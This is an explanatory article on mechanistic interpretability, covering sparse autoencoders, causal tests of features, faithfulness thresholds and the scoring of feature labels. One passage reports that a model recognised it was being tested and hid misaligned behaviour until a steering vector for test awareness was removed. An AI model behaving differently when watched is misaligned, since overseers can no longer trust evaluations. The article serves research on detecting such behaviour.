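# Testing whether a few interpretable features explain a neural network's behaviour

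## What features are and how they are extracted from a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe the computations inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. Many of its results explain something a network does using a few features, each with a readable label such as "plural noun" or "legal text". A feature is a direction or unit in the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that researchers propose carries one piece of information.

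The claim that a handful of features explains a behaviour can be true in a weak sense without being true in a stronger one. In the weakest sense, the features merely correlate with the behaviour. In a stronger sense, researchers can change the behaviour by raising or lowering the features' activations. Stronger still, the model uses the features to compute its output when nobody intervenes. In the strongest sense, the features account for most of the behaviour, and the rest of the network contributes little. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats prediction, control and mechanism as different claims that need different tests. For instance, a feature can predict the sentiment of a text without playing any part in how the model judges sentiment.

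### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use an example small enough to follow all the way through. After "The teacher" a competent model favours "is"; after "The teachers" it favours "are". To turn this into a number they take the metric

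m = log P("are") − log P("is"),

which is positive when the plural verb is the likelier one. A model that gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" a probability of 0.02 scores log 10, or about 2.3. The behaviour to explain is that m is negative after "The teacher" and positive after "The teachers".

The models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their layout in the form most interpretability work now uses. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted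 sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number. The activations, which are the values the model computes as it runs, change with the text even though the weights are fixed after training.

All the layers communicate through the residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and writes to it by adding its own output. After "The teachers", the stream at the last position starts as the vector for "teachers", each layer adds to it in turn, and the model computes its scores for "is" and "are" from the final sum. The information that distinguishes plural from singular must be somewhere in that sum, but it need not be in any single coordinate. The coordinates have no special role, because rotating the whole stream, together with every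 matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A search for features in the residual stream is therefore a search for directions. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which gives some reason to hope that a single neuron might represent a single thing.

### Why single neurons seemed hard to read

Neurons often seem to respond to more than one concept. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of polysemantic neurons. One, in the image model Inception v1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a network's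 behaviour harder to explain. If a neuron responds to both plural nouns and recipe headings, a high value after "The teachers" is ambiguous, and switching the neuron off also affects how the network processes recipe headings.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition in very small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, no longer all at right angles. If two directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like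 a faint presence of the other, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because overlapping features seldom occur at once.

Bricken and colleagues called superposition only one potential cause of polysemantic neurons, because training can produce such neurons without it. Suppose a model has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ log 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. The superposition account came into dispute again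 in 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation and that most neurons have one main job. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that the number of neurons a model needs for each token grows with the model's size.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions, more numerous than the neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x and returns one number fᵢ for each feature in the dictionary, by a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each fᵢ by that feature's direction vᵢ,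 a vector of length one, and adds the results to a constant vector b. What the sum fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error, ε:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small on average, over a very large number of activations:

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error falls as the reconstruction becomes more accurate. The other term, the sparsity penalty (or "L1" penalty), grows in proportion to the total feature activation and so pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The researcher picks the constant λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Later variants produce sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder,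 for example, keeps a fixed number of features for each input and sets the others to zero.

In a toy example, the activations have two coordinates, the dictionary holds three features, b = (0.1, 0.1), and the model produces x = (2.8, 0.95) after "The teachers". The encoder subtracts b to get (2.7, 0.85), applies the weights below, subtracts 0.0625 from each result and sets negative values to zero.

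| Feature | Direction v | Encoder weights | Activation f |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural noun | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2 |
| word about schools | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1 |
| singular noun | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.75) | 0 |

The decoder then computes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.1) = (2.7, 0.9). The true vector was (2.8, 0.95), so the error is (0.1, 0.05). After "The teacher", with x = (−1.325, 0.95), the same encoder returns 0 for plural, 1 for schools and 2 for singular.

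Three features fit into two coordinates here because a noun is never singular and plural at once, so those two features can point in opposite directions along one line. Elhage and colleagues found such opposed pairs in their toy models. The plural and school directions overlap, so a word about schools that is neither singular nor plural would register as 0.6 of a plural if measured along the plural direction alone. The encoder's weight of −0.75 cancels this false reading.

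The error in this example comes from the penalty. With λ = 0.2, the solution above has a squared error of 0.0125 and a penalty of 0.6, which add up to 0.6125. The same two features could reproduce x exactly, with activations of 2.0625 and 1.0625, but the penalty alone would then be 0.625. So the autoencoder shrinks the activations slightly and leaves the difference in ε. Here ε contains some information about grammatical number, since the 0.1 in its first coordinate lies along the plural direction. A real error term may also contain content for which the dictionary has no direction. The language model's later layers receive all of x, including the error, so the error may affect the behaviour. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the errors made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Their explanations include the error terms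 as separate, unlabelled items.

A small reconstruction error also does not show that the dictionary contains the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common but most rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The best, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43%. Recovery cannot be checked this way in a real language model, because the true directions are unknown. An inactive feature is also weak evidence that the information it represents is absent. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a dictionary can split one concept among several features, or let a specialised feature absorb part of a general one, so that a feature labelled "plural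 noun" stays at zero on certain plural nouns even though the information is present elsewhere.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build their explanations in *Circuit Tracing* from a variant of the transcoder. A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections among them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behaviour.

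### From a contrast to a few labelled features

To explain a given behaviour, a researcher has to pick out the features that matter for it from a dictionary of tens of thousands. The usual procedure starts with two groups of texts, one that shows the behaviour or property and one that does not. For the agreement example, these might be 1,000 openings with a plural subject and 1,000 with a singular one. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records every feature's activation, and ranks the features by how much their activation differs between the groups. The top few become the candidates. To label each one, the researcher collects the texts or tokens on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common.

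Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, followed this procedure to test it. They compared step-by-step solutions to problems with ordinary web text. For each text they took each feature's highest activation at any token, and they ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation. (If a feature averages 2.0 on plural openings and 0.4 on singular ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.8, then d = 2.) They kept the top 100 features in each setting, out of 16,384 for the Gemma 3 models. The average d of these features ranged from about 0.7 to 1.0, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions. Earlier studies had called features chosen this way "reasoning features".

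Each step in the procedure records correlations, and none intervenes in the model's computation. The contrast between groups of texts is the first weak point, because two groups never differ in only one respect. Step-by-step solutions contain "Wait" and "Let" far more often than web pages do. Plural openings contain more words ending in "s", so a feature for that spelling would separate "The teachers" from "The teacher" just as well as a feature for grammatical number. Both would rank highly, since the ranking is based only on how well a feature separates the groups. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, reshuffle their samples among the groups 200 times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. This is a sensible precaution against flukes, but it doesn't rule out the spelling feature, because the groups really do differ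 in spelling.

A set of features can also be small because researchers chose to keep only the top 100, or the top two. That cut-off doesn't show how many features the behaviour depends on. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the differences between the two classes were modest, about 0.1 in either direction, and spread across many features. Two of these features were interpreted. One was most active on tokens such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta", and the other on "think", "remember" and "must", along with several common function words. The paper calls the second interpretation suggestive and doesn't claim that either feature causes reasoning. A less careful researcher could have presented these two features as the cause.

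Another weakness of labels is that they are based on the texts where the feature is strongest, selected after the fact, and several descriptions usually fit those texts. Ma and colleagues took candidate reasoning features and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each one into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the setting, became measurably more active, though the text contained no more reasoning than before.

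Even a correct label does not show that the model uses the feature. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the activations, so a feature can capture a regular pattern in them that no later layer uses. Suppose the dictionary for the agreement example contains a feature that is active on every plural noun and no singular one, while the layers that determine the verb form get grammatical number from a different direction. The feature would rank first and its label would fit every text on the list, but removing it would not change m.

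## Stating the claim so that a test can refute it

"These two features explain subject–verb agreement" can mean any of the four things distinguished earlier, and at least two more. An experiment that refutes one of these six claims may leave the other five standing, so a researcher has to choose among them before running anything. For two features labelled "plural noun" and "singular noun", the claims are:

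1. The labels describe the features. One is active on plural nouns and little else, the other on singular nouns.
2. The features predict the behaviour. Anyone who knows their activations can tell whether the model will favour "are" or "is".
3. Changing the features changes the behaviour.
4. The unmodified model uses the features to choose the verb.
5. These two features account for most of the behaviour.
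6. No other set of similar size does so.

### The evidence each claim needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about features as weak, moderate or stronger. For the plural-noun feature, their scheme comes out roughly like this:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | The texts where the feature is most active contain plural nouns | The label predicts, on new texts, where the feature is active and where it is not | The label also survives hard cases ("children", "boss") and separates the feature from similar ones |
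| The feature predicts the behaviour | Its activation correlates with m on the texts that served to find it | It predicts m on new texts, next to a relevant baseline | It still predicts m on other kinds of sentence, after checks for confounders and leaked data, against a baseline with the same information |
| Changing the feature changes the behaviour | The verb flips in a few selected examples | The edit beats a baseline across a test set, with a check on other abilities | The edit beats equally well-tuned alternatives and survives rewording, with known side effects |
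| The unmodified model uses the feature | The feature is active when the model writes "are" | A targeted edit moves m as predicted | The effect tracks grammatical number, survives controls for reconstruction error, and comes with tests of other possible routes |

Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so a paper can have strong evidence for a label and weak evidence for a mechanism.

Editing a feature gives stronger evidence that the feature can control the model's behaviour than that the model normally uses it. If raising the plural feature makes the model write "The teacher are", the feature can control the verb. It may still play no part in the model's choice of verb without the edit, because the edit can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may normally use the feature but have a second pathway that compensates when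 the feature is removed.

The survey gives no grades for the last two claims, which concern a whole set of features. To show that a small set accounts for most of the behaviour, a researcher has to ablate everything outside it, replacing the other internal values with uninformative ones such as zeros or averages, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If m differs by 4.0 between plural and singular openings in the intact model, and by 3.2 when only the two features are left, the set preserves 80% of the difference. Interpretability researchers call this share faithfulness. Testing whether the set is unique requires a separate search for other sets. Finding one that is equally small and equally good refutes the claim, but failing to find one supports it only for the kinds of set that the search covered.

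### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the causal ladder, a three-rung scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association is about whether A and B occur together, which an observer can learn by watching. Intervention is about whether B changes when somebody sets A. A counterfactual is about whether B would have been different, in a case that has already occurred, if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

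Their example of association is a linear classifier that predicts a text's sentiment from the activations in a model's twelfth layer. Suppose the classifier is right on 92% of new texts. Sentiment is then decodable from layer 12, meaning an outside program can extract it. But the model may not use this information, since the activations and the model's output might both depend on something else that earlier layers represent.

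On the second rung, the researcher sets the feature's activation f to a chosen value, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the average of the metric with and without the change:

E[m | do(f = 0)] against E[m]

The notation do(f = 0) means that the experimenter set f to zero, rather than that f happened to be zero. Suppose that setting the plural feature to zero lowers the mean of m over 1,000 plural openings from 2.0 to 1.0. Then changing the feature changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. But the same drop in the mean could occur if m fell by 1.0 on every opening, or if it fell by 2.0 on half of them and stayed the same on the other half.

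A counterfactual claim is about a single run, such as the claim that m would have been negative after "The teachers" without the plural feature. Pearl's method for evaluating such claims has three steps: inferring from the observed run everything else that determined the outcome, changing the one variable, and computing the new outcome with the rest held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching experiments carry out only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional findings stated in stronger language.

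For raw activations this seems too strict. A transformer computes its probabilities deterministically from its weights and the text, so a second run on "The teachers" with one activation changed gives exactly the m that would have resulted. (Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with a counterfactual.) The difficulty remains for claims about concepts. "If the model had taken the noun for a singular, it would have written 'is'" follows from the second run only if the edit changed grammatical number and nothing else.

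### What exactly is being measured

Knowing the rung does not fully specify the question. "The plural feature matters for agreement" could refer to how accurately f predicts the sign of m, or to how much m drops on average when f is set to zero. These are different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it perfectly. The second estimand also depends on the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations the claim covers. Setting f to zero is a different manipulation from replacing it with its value from another text.

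Joshi and colleagues add a third notion, the equivalence class, which contains all the explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. In their example, looking at two iron filings, weighing them and picking them up does not reveal that only one is magnetised, but a magnet does. In the agreement example, a feature for plural nouns and a feature for words ending in "s" are in the same class as long as every noun tested is regular. Testing more openings like "The teachers" would not separate them, but a few like "The children" and "The boss" would. Since the evidence cannot favour one explanation over others in its class, a well-stated claim lists the rivals that remain in that class.

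### Two common overstatements

The difference between sufficient and necessary features is easiest to see in a model small enough to write down. Let two features, a and b, each equal 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and let the model compute

m = 4 · max(a, b) − 2,

which is 2 after "The teachers" and −2 after "The teacher". Now apply activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. Copying a = 1 from the plural run into the singular run raises m from −2 to 2, so a is sufficient for the plural verb. Setting a to 0 in the plural run leaves m at 2, because b is still 1, so a is not necessary. If the model computes 4 · min(a, b) − 2 instead, the results trade places: copying a alone changes nothing, and removing it drops m to −2.

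Joshi and colleagues discuss researchers who patch a set of components, see the output shift, and call the set "the mechanism" for the behaviour. The experiment shows sufficiency at most. In their formal statement, it shows only that the patch changes the average output, which can happen without producing the behaviour. Calling the set "the mechanism" also implies that the model needs these components and that no others would do. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test in both directions, by restoring the behaviour and by breaking it. That helps, but testing the features one at a time can still mislead. In the max model, a and b are each sufficient and unnecessary, and only removing both shows that the model depends on the pair. A claim that a feature is necessary therefore has to state what else is left intact.

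Steering can lead to a similar overstatement. The researcher adds a multiple α of a direction v to the activations, and the output shifts steadily as α grows. People then conclude that the model represents the concept along v. Joshi and colleagues accept the result as evidence of control, but point out that v may mix several concepts, that other directions may work equally well, and that the edit may exploit a shortcut outside the model's normal computation. In the case of agreement, suppose a direction only raises the final layer's score for the word "are". Adding it would raise m smoothly, even though the direction has nothing to do with the subject of the sentence. After "Yesterday the teacher", however, it would not favour "were" over "was", whereas a direction for plural subjects should. Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that v works in new contexts and affects only the intended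 concept before anyone claims that the model represents the concept along v.

Choosing the right verb for a finding is hard. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 published claims could be taken to assert more than the method had established. Their guide for that exercise puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, the top of the ladder, but the checklist for authors in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" under association, the bottom rung. Since even a careful paper can classify the verb inconsistently, a report is safer stating the estimand and leaving the verb out.

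### What to fix before seeing the results

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets three conditions for a falsifiable claim: a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. It finds that many current interpretations fall short, partly because the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs. Criteria are most useful when set before the results are known. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that if a claim misses a numerical threshold set in advance, researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim that passes. It credits three of its most useful findings to such failures, including the finding that estimates from a standard shortcut for patching ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of models' explanations of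 themselves, also fixed its design choices before any look at the test data.

The choices that matter most are the inputs, the metric, the intervention, the size of the feature set, and the score that would count as failure. The inputs need to include cases where the claim and its rivals predict different results, and they must differ from those used to find the features. The choice of metric alone can determine whether the claim passes. For example, if an ablation lowers m from 3.0 to 0.5 on every plural opening, the behaviour is 83% gone when measured by the size of m, but fully intact when measured by the share of openings where the model still prefers "are".

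The choice of intervention affects the result just as much. In the earlier two-coordinate example, lowering the plural feature from 2 to 0 after "The teachers" moves the activation vector by (−2, 0). Setting both features to their values after "The teacher", 0 and 2, moves it twice as far, by (−4, 0), because the two directions are opposites. Both procedures "remove the plural information", but a researcher who tries both and reports only the one with the larger effect has not tested the claim.

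The claim needs to limit the number of features in the set, because larger sets nearly always look more faithful. A set containing every feature in the dictionary leaves out only the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues count that error as part of the explanation, which raises the faithfulness score but makes a smaller share of the explanation interpretable.

With these choices made, the vague claim "a few interpretable features explain how the model handles agreement" might become the following:

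> The test uses 200 pairs of openings, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", that played no part in choosing the features. Some pairs have irregular plurals. In the residual stream of Pythia-70M after layer 3, at the noun, we replace the error term and every feature except "plural noun" and "singular noun" with its average over all 400 openings. The difference in mean m between plural and singular openings will keep at least 70% of its original size. Without those replacements, swapping the two features' values within a pair will reverse the sign of m in at least 80% of pairs. The claim fails if either result falls below its threshold, or if any of 100 random pairs of features does as well as these two.

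If the original difference is 4.0, any value below 2.8 refutes the claim. The 70% threshold has no theoretical basis, and another researcher might reasonably demand 90%, but both would agree on whether the prediction came true. Because the noun is the last word of the opening, any information about its number must pass through the place where the experimenter intervenes to reach the later layers. The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It does not cover sentences like "The teachers near the school", larger models, or pairs of features that a deliberate search might find.

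Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that passing such a test is not the same as identifying the mechanism. A score measures what changed when someone intervened. Attributing that change to one particular mechanism requires assumptions, which they want authors to list. For patching, the main ones are that the components cover all the causal routes, that the patch does not activate a dormant route, and that the metric captures the property of interest. For sparse autoencoders, one assumption is that the dictionary contains the model's own features and not an arbitrary alternative. Authors should then stress-test at least one assumption and state what happens to the conclusion if it fails. The irregular nouns in the agreement example provide such a test. If the swap works for "teachers" and fails for "children", the finding is about spelling rather than grammatical number. Lin and Liu borrow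 the norm from econometrics, where it gave people stated assumptions to argue over, though they concede it did not end disputes about causes.

### Does the mechanism matter if the method works?

This much care makes sense if the aim is a true account of the mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025, questions that aim. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, was disappointed by the progress, and now judges interpretability by what it achieves on well-chosen tasks. Its researchers start from a distant goal, such as being able to evaluate future models for safety, and then pick a "proxy task" that they can measure on present models and that tracks progress towards the goal. A proxy is good enough if success on it would change a researcher's mind about how close the goal is.

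The team's main argument is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The error fell, but nobody could say what a lower, non-zero error meant. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features would generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

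A second case shows that researchers can change a model's behaviour without a full account of what happens inside it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

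Google DeepMind's team counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, so the rewritten claim about agreement has the right form to qualify. The team distrusts validation that stays within the vocabulary of interpretability, such as "this feature is causally meaningful and its label fits". It considers a visible change in what the model does better evidence. It also warns against optimising a proxy too hard. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception.

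Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion presupposes what it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it depends on something inside the model that will also affect performance on the goal. If a rival internal explanation predicts the same success on the proxy but failure on the goal, that rival must be ruled out first. They argue that the classifiers disappointed because the training data did not determine which features should generalise, which made this a predictable failure of identification.

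That diagnosis came after the fact, however, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that testing such predictions in advance is future work. Testing the classifiers on unfamiliar data, as the pragmatists recommend, exposed the problem without any theory of identifiability. The reply is stronger where nobody can run that check, as with models that do not exist yet. In the Sonnet case, the steering vector might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour and so caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team raises this possibility and thinks it unlikely, but the 8% is evidence of the model's real tendencies only if the vector did not cause the behaviour in this way. The same applies to simpler behaviours. A vector that corrects the verb in ten thousand varied sentences will probably correct it in the next thousand like them, whether it acts on grammatical number or on the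 letter "s", but the difference matters for kinds of sentence that nobody has tried.

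## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

Testing a direction's label means checking, for example, whether the direction stands for grammatical number or for the letter "s". Dictionaries hold too many features for people to check each label by hand, so researchers usually have language models write and test the labels.

### How language models write and score labels

*SAEBench* (2025) is a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. In it, a language model writes each feature's label from the texts that activate the feature most strongly and others chosen at random, with a preference for higher activations. The active tokens are highlighted in these texts. The labels are short phrases, typically 10 to 20 tokens long according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and they describe what activates a feature. Other labels, such as "promotes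 plural verbs", describe a feature's effect on the output, and testing them requires intervening on the feature.

To score a label, a second language model (the judge) reads it along with new texts and predicts where the feature is active. There are three common versions of the task:

- In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the judge predicts a number for every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.
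- In detection, the judge only decides whether a text activates the feature at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the saving from this simpler task and cheaper judges at about 150-fold. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) calls detection more "forgiving", because a label can pass by describing the right kind of text without identifying the right token.
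- In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

### Why a good score can mislead

SAEBench uses a form of detection with 14 texts per feature: two where the feature is most active, two more sampled with a preference for high activations, and ten random ones. If a feature is rare, a judge that answers "no" every time is right on ten of the 14, or 71%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on positives and negatives, would give that judge 50%.

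Random negatives are also easy to reject. Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns for school staff, but its label is "text about schools". Few random web pages mention schools, so a judge using this wrong label can still separate the active examples from the random ones almost perfectly. A page about one teacher in one school would expose the mistake, but a random sample will seldom contain one.

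The way a test is built can make it possible to find the right answers without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. In texts that activated the feature (the positives), the software marked every token with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In the other texts (the negatives), it marked a fixed number of tokens, based on the average count of all active tokens in the positives, including weakly active ones. The negatives therefore had 3.6 marks on average and the positives 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks, ignoring the label and the words. Given the number of marks on the negatives, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models that had read the labels.

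This doesn't mean that the judges were counting marks. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the score of one judge, a Llama model, did not change, and Chen does not find that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 84% says little about a label when a rule that never reads the label gets 97%. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score, and repeating the test with labels shuffled among features. A score counts as evidence for a label only if the real label beats the rule and a shuffled one does not. On texts cut at random positions, one judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it read the right label, and 0.01 when it read a shuffled one. (Dictionaries of random directions can also earn good label scores, which calls for a separate comparison.)

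An accurate label may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features from two models that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The features have only 235 different labels between them, and the most common one, "plural nouns", covers 101 features across 18 layers. On average, a label narrows the choice to about seven features. The 101 "plural nouns" features differ from one another. According to the notes that came with the labels, some are active in algebra or scientific text, and some predict "are" or "were".

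Some of this repetition is harmless, since a plural-noun feature is expected to appear in several layers of the residual stream. But it complicates claims about a small set of features. The claim "the plural-noun feature determines the verb" refers to one candidate among many, and if a researcher removes that one, the others may still supply the information.

McCann proposes scoring a label against the feature's closest rivals, meaning other features that tend to be active on the same texts. For each rival, the judge reads the label and compares two texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only the rival. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the first text as the more likely match. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight rivals and four pairs for each, the judge assesses 32 pairs per feature. McCann has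 not yet tried the method with a language model as judge. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a screen that needs less computation, comparing the similarity of features' directions with the similarity of their labels. Nearly identical labels on features with very different directions suggest that the labels are too broad.

### When a feature is silent although its concept is present

If researchers choose their positive texts by the feature's activation, they will never see a case where the concept is present and the feature is inactive, so they need to measure recall as well as precision. Precision is the share of tokens activating the feature that fit the label, and recall is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 640 of 1,000 plural nouns and on 20 of 1,000 other words. A list of its top texts would make it look like a perfect plural-noun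 feature, but its precision is 97% and its recall is 64%.

One cause of low recall is feature splitting, where the dictionary divides a concept among several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for words beginning with L in a dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. To detect a split, they train a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of the concept. A researcher who knows about a split can easily correct for it by treating the parts as a group.

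Feature absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3 of the same model, one feature was active on most words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word, and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. Chanin and colleagues had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the raw activations as input, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as much along this direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, which showed that the "short" feature had absorbed the information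 about the first letter.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let "starts with S" and "short" be directions of length one at right angles, both present with strength 1. Two separate features need activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces their sum with an activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the autoencoder reaches a lower loss by using the single feature and leaving "starts with S" off for this word. The penalty can be reduced in the same way whenever one concept implies another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates.

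In the agreement example, a feature for the word "children" might have absorbed the plural information. Ablating the inactive "plural noun" feature would then leave m unchanged, which could wrongly suggest that the model does not use grammatical number here. The researcher should therefore train a probe on the raw activations before drawing a conclusion. If the probe detects the plural where the "plural noun" feature is inactive, the information is present, and ablating the active features one at a time may show which of them carries it. This works only in layers where the information is still at the noun. In Gemma 2 2B, attention has moved information about a word's first letter to the final token by layer 17, and ablations at the original word have little effect after that.

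### Four tests, in order

The following tests become more demanding as they go. All of them need texts that played no part in writing the label.

1. Start with held-out positives, collected in two ways. To measure precision, sample texts from the feature's whole range of activation, including weak activations. To measure recall, sample texts that contain the concept without looking at the feature.
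2. Add hard negatives, which share surface cues with the positives but lack the concept. For "plural noun" these include "boss", "perhaps" and the verb in "she runs".
3. Insert the feature's favourite tokens into unrelated text. If the label names something broader than those tokens, such as reasoning or deception, the feature should stay quiet.
4. Paraphrase texts that activate the feature, keeping the meaning and changing the wording. The feature should stay active.

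The results that count against a label depend on what the label means. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a control has to preserve whatever should stay constant according to the claim being tested. A feature labelled "the word 'wait'" should respond when "wait" is inserted and stop responding when a paraphrase removes it. If a feature responds to "teachers" inserted into a recipe, that cannot refute the label "plural noun", because the word is still a plural noun there, but it would refute the label "reasoning".

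### The case of the reasoning features

Several groups have reported features for reasoning. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for behaviours such as backtracking in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long chains of thought. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, looked for features behind step-by-step solutions in two Pythia models. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for reasoning features in a dictionary of 65,536 features from layer 19 of a smaller version of R1 based on Llama 8B.

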